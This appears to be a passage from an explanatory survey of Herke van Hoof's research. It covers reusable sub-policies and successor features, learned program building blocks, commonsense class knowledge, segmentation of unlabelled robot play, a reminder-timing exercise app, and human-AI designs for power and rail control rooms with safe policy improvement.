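Here φ is a list with one entry per exit. Every entry is 0 until the agent reaches an exit, and then that exit's entry is 1. The list ψ therefore records how likely the sub-policy is to end at each exit, discounted for the time it takes. If w lists what each exit is worth in some task, the value of the sub-policy is just

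Q(s, a) = w·ψ(s, a),

which means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results. When the task changes, w changes but ψ does not.

Suppose one sub-policy goes to a nearby coffee machine and has an entry of 0.9 for that exit, while another goes to a distant machine and has an entry of 0.7 for its exit. If the distant machine is next to the offices, arriving there might be worth 0.9, compared with 0.6 at the nearby machine. The nearby trip then has a value of 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 and the distant one 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, so the agent should go to the distant machine.

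The worth of each exit comes from planning backwards through the diagram. Once the agent has coffee and mail, reaching an office is worth 1. Arriving at a mail point with coffee in hand is worth the best discounted chance of reaching an office from there, and so on back to the start. Formally, the program repeats the update

wⱼ(u) ← max w(u′)·ψ(eⱼ, a)

until the numbers settle. In this formula u is the progress so far, eⱼ is the exit the agent reaches, u′ is the progress after reaching it, and the maximum is over all actions and sub-policies. For the coffee-and-mail task, this comes to 24 numbers: six exits for each of the four stages before the finish. The agent then takes whichever action has the highest value at each step, and needs no further practice.

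Whether the result is optimal depends on which sub-policies the agent has learned. Kuric and colleagues use a *convex coverage set*, which contains a best sub-policy for every possible w. The algorithm starts with sub-policies that each aim for a single exit. It then searches for values of w where a new sub-policy could do better, trains that sub-policy, and repeats until no further improvement is possible. The researchers proved that, with a complete set, the combined policy is optimal for any task that such a diagram can describe, even if the environment is partly random.

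They compared the method with ordinary Q-learning, which learns each task from scratch, and with the Logical Options Framework, a 2021 method that trains one option per exit. They tested all three on the office floor and on a delivery grid of 225 squares with four exits, using three tasks in each environment and five runs per task. The new method reached optimal performance first in both environments, and Q-learning was the slowest. Early in training on the delivery grid, the new method performed very badly because it still lacked sub-policies that the tasks required. On the coffee-and-mail task, the Logical Options Framework settled on a longer path because it did not look far enough ahead.

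Planning also took less computation, because the new method computes values only for the exits, while the options method computes one for every square. With 15 sub-policies, the new method needs 4 × 15 = 60 evaluations per stage of the task for one round of planning on the delivery grid, compared with 225 × 4 = 900 for the options method. On the office floor, the figures are 72 and 726.

A third environment shows why one sub-policy per exit is not always enough. The agent crosses a grid to reach either of two goals while a random wind blows it up or down. It should keep to the middle and commit to a goal as late as possible, but an option that aims for one goal commits at the start. The coverage set includes a sub-policy that values both goals equally. The agent took 19.7 steps on average with the coverage set and 22.7 with the options method. The results varied widely (± 3.65 and ± 5.72),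 so the proof is stronger evidence for the advantage than this experiment.

The main limitation is that the set can grow too large to compute when there are many exits. A partial set can be used instead, with a bounded loss in performance. Someone also has to specify the exits and draw the diagram for each task. The environments were small grids. The agent can solve a new task without more learning only if the task involves places it already knows.

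### Learning the pieces of a program

*Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (Macfarlane, Bonnet and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns its own building blocks for programs and infers each program from examples of inputs and outputs. It is not a reinforcement learning method, but it relies on a similar modular structure, in which a program is a sequence of reusable steps. One network generates a sequence of symbols, and another executes them one at a time. The two networks learn the meaning of the symbols together during training. For a new problem, the system adjusts its initial sequence by gradient descent until the program fits the examples.

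In one test, the system trained on programs that shift a list by one to five places. It developed one symbol for a shift of one and another for a shift of two, and could then represent a shift of eight with four of the first and two of the second. It solved 99% of test problems with shifts of six to ten places, and 91% in another test that combined operations that had appeared only separately in training. The competing methods reached at most 3% and 29%. Without its search, the system scored 0% and 17%. On DeepCoder, a harder benchmark, Macfarlane and colleagues found it competitive with a method that had access to the correct programs during training. It cannot represent "if" statements or a general instruction such as "add k" for any k, and its search takes a lot of computation.

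## The Hybrid Intelligence Centre and research on learning with people

Much of van Hoof's work on learning with people is tied to the Hybrid Intelligence Centre, a joint programme of Dutch universities that runs from 2020 to 2029. The centre studies how to combine human and machine intelligence to extend human intellect rather than replace it. According to Amsterdam Data Science's *Hybrid Intelligence Centre Launched*, the Dutch Ministry of Education, Culture and Science granted the programme €20 million over ten years, and Frank van Harmelen of VU Amsterdam leads it. VU Amsterdam's *Hybrid Intelligence* lists four lines of research. The collaborative line covers machines that work well alongside people with different strengths, and the adaptive line covers coping with changes in the team and its surroundings. The responsible line covers building legal and ethical limits into a system's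 design, and the explainable line covers how people and machines explain their aims to each other.

Amsterdam Data Science names van Harmelen, Maarten de Rijke and Max Welling as three of the six principal investigators. Van Hoof is not one of the three, and his documented role in the Centre is research, supervision and teaching. He also co-wrote *A Research Agenda for Hybrid Intelligence* (Akata, Balliet et al., 2020) with 25 others.

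The part of the agenda closest to his field is about adaptive systems. Such a system has to keep learning after deployment because its users, tasks and surroundings change, but some of what it learns may be unsafe. Akata and colleagues suggest limiting this through the reward, symbolic rules, or the way the system explores. For the robot hand with its rod, these could be a penalty for pressing too hard, a rule that forbids pressure above some level, or exploration only close to movements that have already proved safe. The agenda also covers adapting to a change without relearning everything. Van Hoof had worked on transfer between tasks before, but the agenda has so many authors that it is unclear which passages are his.

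An early recruitment notice on van Hoof's University of Amsterdam site offered a doctoral position with the Hybrid Intelligence Centre on using symbolic knowledge as prior knowledge in reinforcement learning. Niklas Höpner very likely took the post, since his thesis fits that description and the Centre helped fund the research. In 2025 van Hoof advertised a doctorate at VU Amsterdam on robots that learn from flexible human input, with Kim Baraka as main supervisor. Floris den Hengst's postdoctoral project with van Hoof and Annette ten Teije is about medical decisions, and he describes it as reinforcement learning for "patient-centric decision-making".

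The two-day course that van Hoof co-organised took place in October 2025, after a similar one in 2023. TU Delft's *SIKS course on Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Hybrid Intelligence* explains the reason for the course: reinforcement learning has done well where an agent acts alone, but using it as an assistant or collaborator "raises specific challenges".

### Class knowledge as a guide to learning

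Höpner's first paper with van Hoof and Ilaria Tiddi of VU Amsterdam was about common sense. Suppose an agent in a household game has to put things where people would expect to find them, and it has learned that apples and pears go in the fridge. If it can use the fact that plums are also fruit, it can reasonably guess that a plum goes there too. An agent that treats every object as unrelated has to learn where the plum goes from scratch.

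Facts of this kind are freely available in *knowledge graphs*, large databases that link things by relations such as "is a kind of". Earlier researchers had given agents facts from one such graph, ConceptNet, but the facts helped only when people selected them for the particular game. In *Leveraging class abstraction for commonsense reinforcement learning via residual policy gradient methods*, Höpner, Tiddi and van Hoof (2022) used only class membership, which a program can extract automatically and should be useful in many games.

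The program describes each state several times, first with the objects themselves, then with their classes, then with broader classes. A separate neural network scores the actions at each level, and the policy adds the scores and turns them into probabilities. If the algorithm trains all the networks together, the one that sees individual objects may learn the whole task, and the agent will again be lost when it meets a plum. Höpner and his co-authors therefore trained the network at level i to improve only

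πᵢ = softmax(fᵢ + fᵢ₊₁ + … + fₙ),

where f stands for the scores from each level, n is the broadest level and softmax is the conversion into probabilities. The broadest network must do as well as it can without the others. Each finer one learns a correction, such as that bananas are fruit but belong in a bowl.

In games where an object's class determined what to do with it, the agent needed less experience than agents using the earlier methods and handled unseen objects better. Learning could suffer when the knowledge graph grouped objects wrongly. Like the symmetric networks in the previous section, the method reduces the data needed only if the prior knowledge fits the task.

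### Learning instructions from unlabelled recordings

A later paper uses recordings of behaviour as the source of knowledge. To train a robot to follow instructions, researchers usually collect examples that pair an instruction, such as "open the drawer", with a recording of someone doing it. The robot then learns by *imitation*, copying the recorded actions without needing a reward. Labelling the recordings is expensive. Letting people steer a robot by remote control and play with whatever is on the table is much cheaper, but it produces one long recording that isn't divided into separate actions.

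In *Data Augmentation for Instruction Following Policies via Trajectory Segmentation*, Höpner (spelled "Hoepner" in the paper), Tiddi and van Hoof (2025) started with a small set of labelled pieces and a large amount of unlabelled recorded play. Their program cuts the recordings into pieces, labels each piece with an instruction and adds the results to the training data. Cutting the recordings is difficult because they contain many pieces, while each labelled example is a single piece.

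Their method, *Play Segmentation*, trains a network to judge whether a piece of recording shows exactly one complete instruction. The labelled pieces supply the positive examples. For negative ones, the researchers take the same pieces and spoil them by starting or stopping at the wrong moment, or by shifting the whole piece earlier or later. Let e(i, t) be the network's probability that the piece from step i to step t is complete. The probability that a piece starting at i ends at j, and not before, is

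P(i, j) = [1 − e(i, i)] × [1 − e(i, i+1)] × … × [1 − e(i, j−1)] × e(i, j).

The program chooses the cuts that give the highest product of these probabilities over the whole recording. Suppose a robot opens a drawer in steps 1 to 3 and presses a light switch in steps 4 to 6. The network gives 0.9 for the first three steps, 0.8 for the last three, 0.1 for all six together and 0 for every other piece. Cutting after step 3 has a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, while leaving the recording whole has a probability of (1 − 0.9) × 0.1 = 0.01.

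Once the program has found the best way to cut the first three steps, it can reuse that result when cutting the first six, so it doesn't have to try every combination of cuts. Computation still grows with the cube of the recording's length, so doubling the length multiplies it by eight. For long recordings, the program works through one window at a time. If the last piece in a window looks unfinished, the next window starts where that piece began.

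The researchers compared Play Segmentation with two methods for finding actions in videos, UnLoc and TriDet. They trained both to crop a stretch of recording down to the action. This assumes that one can choose a stretch long enough to hold a whole instruction but too short to hold two.

The two test environments were BabyAI and CALVIN. In BabyAI, an agent on a small grid has to go to a named object, such as a red key, among seven others. A program generated the play by carrying out ten tasks in a row. CALVIN has a simulated robot arm at a table and 34 types of task, such as moving blocks, opening doors and switching on lights. People produced the play in recordings of up to 30,838 steps. A single instruction takes between 32 and 64 steps.

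Hoepner and colleagues kept 10% of the labels in BabyAI and 25% in CALVIN, then added pieces until the training set was as large as the fully labelled one. The BabyAI score is the share of tasks the agent solved within 25 steps. The CALVIN score is the average number of instructions the robot completed, out of a sequence of five, before its first failure.

| Training data | BabyAI | CALVIN |
|---|---|---|
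| Starting labels only | 54.4% | 1.23 |
| With randomly cut pieces | 5.3% | 1.17 |
| With pieces from TriDet | 26.1% | 1.39 |
| With pieces from UnLoc | 58.3% | 1.32 |
| With pieces from Play Segmentation | 70.2% | 1.48 |
| With correctly cut pieces, labelled by the program | 84.3% | 1.68 |
| All original labels | 90.7% | 1.70 |

Cutting was harder than labelling. When the pieces were cut correctly, the program's own labels brought the robot close to the result with all human labels. Random cuts ruined the BabyAI agent's performance. They did less harm in CALVIN, where instructions vary less in length and a random piece is more likely to contain most of one action and little of another. The video methods helped in CALVIN for the same reason.

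Play Segmentation closed a little under half of the gap to full labelling in BabyAI and a little over half in CALVIN. In BabyAI it clearly beat an agent trained on 25% of the labels, which scored 64.5%. The corresponding comparison in CALVIN is closer. A robot with half the labels scored 1.41, but the researchers ran only four trials of each, and the scores varied by about 0.09 between trials. The results show that the method was about as good as doubling the labels, but not that it was better.

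In BabyAI, where the true cuts were known, 83% of the program's cuts were correct, but it missed more than a third of the real ones. Only 52% of its labels matched the record. The share of correct labels may be higher, because an agent on its way to a red key may also reach a yellow ball, which would make "go to the yellow ball" a fair description. In CALVIN, the robot tended to improve most on the tasks for which the program found many examples. For real play, the program's cuts can't be checked against true ones, because there is no record of what the person was doing.

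Van Hoof had already worked on learning from demonstrations in several contexts, in a 2019 paper with Thakur, Gamboa Higuera, Precup and Meger that grew out of his McGill connections. The paper uses *Bayesian neural networks*, which work with a range of plausible parameter values instead of a single set. If those values lead to very different predictions, the present situation is probably unlike the demonstrations. This warning, which an ordinary network doesn't give, could allow a robot to stop or ask a person for help.

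### Learning when to send a reminder

In *Reinforcement Learning to Send Reminders at Right Moments in Smartphone Exercise Application* (2021), Shihan Wang, Sporrel and colleagues, including van Hoof, wanted an exercise app to learn when users would welcome a reminder to walk or run. The users were the environment in which the algorithm acted. Every hour during the day, the app decided whether to send a reminder, with a maximum of 14 a week. The state included the hour, the weekday, the user's calendar, the number of reminders left and the time since the last run. The reward was 1 if the user exercised within the hour and 0 otherwise.

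With only 84 decisions a week, learning from scratch would take longer than any user would tolerate. The researchers therefore trained a starting policy in simulation, using records of about 440,000 runs by more than 10,000 people. Data was also scarce in the robot experiments, but here bad attempts annoy users rather than wear out robot parts.

Eleven people enrolled, and the analysis covers the seven who completed the study. They used the app for three weeks without these reminders and one week with them. They clicked on 18 of the 79 reminders (23%). The paper's abstract gives the share of reminders that got a reaction within 50 minutes as 83.3%, but this counts only the 18 that were clicked. The participants exercised six times in total in the final week, one more than the weekly average for the whole study, and four of the six sessions came within five hours of a reminder. Since each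 person received more than one reminder a day, some sessions would have fallen within five hours of one by chance.

Three participants did not think the reminders came at good times, and several blamed the Dutch weather in December, which the app did not take into account. One said that repeated reminders at impossible moments felt "like giving up". The trial was too short for the policy to adapt to anyone, so all seven received reminders from the starting policy. The trial showed that such an app can run and that most users tolerate it. Wang and colleagues had no group with reminders at fixed or random times, so the study cannot show that learned timing gets people to exercise more.

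### AI in control rooms

Since 2023 van Hoof has also worked on AI4REALNET, a European project developing systems for people who run power grids, railways and air traffic. The project began in October 2023 and, according to Politecnico di Milano's *AI4REALNET*, ends in July 2027. CORDIS's *AI-based decision-making for critical systems operations*, a page in the European Union's research database, describes the aim as AI systems that "complement and augment human abilities" in networks that people have traditionally run. The researchers test their methods in simulators of the three kinds of network. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NetWork operation*, a progress report covering work to September 2025, distinguishes full human control, joint control in which people and AI learn from each other, and full control by a trustworthy AI.

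Van Hoof and Frans Oliehoek advertised a postdoctoral post on how reinforcement learning agents can best support human decisions (van Hoof, 2024, *Postdoc position*). AI4REALNET and the Hybrid Intelligence Centre jointly funded the post. A few months later, Sebastiaan de Peuter joined van Hoof's team to work on learning agents and human operators.

The project's ideas are easiest to follow in *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025). Van Hoof, one of its 32 authors, is listed as contributing to the concept, methods, investigation and editing, but not to the first draft. It is a position paper based on earlier research and workshops with network operators, so it proposes designs without testing them.

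The operators can face time pressure. If an overloaded power line will disconnect itself in fifteen minutes and the remedy takes ten to work, the operator has five minutes to decide. An AI can search the many possible remedies faster than a person. But Mussi and colleagues argue that a person who only watches while the AI does all the work soon becomes tired and inattentive, and over time loses the skill to take over. They propose making the operator a "director" who sets goals for one or more AI agents. For example, an operator might decide to reduce the load in a region by 20%, and the agents would work out which generators to start and where to send the power.

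This division resembles the options in van Hoof's earlier research, which aimed to learn from less data. Mussi and colleagues also expect the hierarchy to make the system easier to understand, because an operator can check a goal and a short list of steps more easily than the output of one large network. They admit there is little evidence so far on whether more transparency improves operators' performance.

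To build trust, they want operators to try out alternatives with the AI and discover where it fails, since operators would still have to take an explanation alone on faith. They also suggest that an assistant could estimate an operator's stress from bodily signals and adjust what it displays without the operator being explicitly aware of it. This fits badly with their approach to trust, because an operator who does not know why the display has changed will find it harder to judge the system.

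For safety, the paper calls for guarantees of minimum performance in rare situations, tests under extreme conditions and a way to return to manual control. Its railway example has a simpler protection, a signalling system independent of the AI that reschedules trains. A bad schedule can therefore cause delays but cannot put two trains on a collision course.

Adi Watzman's 2026 workshop paper with den Hengst is about a related kind of guarantee. Van Hoof's University of Amsterdam news page gives its title as *Toward Iterative Safe Policy Improvement* and lists Thiago Dias Simão as the third author. In *safe policy improvement*, an algorithm has records of how an existing policy behaved and looks for a better one without trying it out first. The usual requirement is that

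V(new policy) ≥ V(old policy) − ζ

with a probability of at least 1 − δ, where ζ is the largest acceptable loss and δ is a small risk of exceeding it. If the records say little about some action, the algorithm keeps to what the old policy did. "Iterative" in the title refers to repeating such improvements. The Darmstadt policy search, which also stayed close to the data, gave no such guarantee. For a power grid, the guarantee matters more than the speed of learning. It covers only what the reward measures, however, so a policy could meet it and still do harm that nobody included in the reward.

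### Statements on risk and human control

The research agenda that van Hoof signed in 2020 warns that when an AI excels at a narrow task, users may overestimate what else it can do and rely on it where it is incompetent, "with potentially catastrophic consequences". Its remedy is to keep human experts involved. The 2025 paper on control rooms goes further and treats an expert who only supervises as a weak safeguard. Both are collective positions that van Hoof accepted by signing, though he might have worded them differently.

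The papers with Höpner and Tiddi are better evidence of van Hoof's own views because they have only three authors. In 2022 the three wrote that common sense matters for cooperation between people and machines because useful interaction requires knowledge that a machine cannot learn from its own experience. This gives prior knowledge a second purpose in van Hoof's work, besides reducing the amount of data a machine needs to learn.

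Their 2025 paper ends with a short ethics statement naming two main risks of agents that follow instructions: the agent may carry out an instruction incorrectly, or someone may use it to do harm. They write that research like theirs reduces the first risk but increases the second, because a more capable agent is also easier to exploit. They call this a trade-off and do not propose a way to resolve it.
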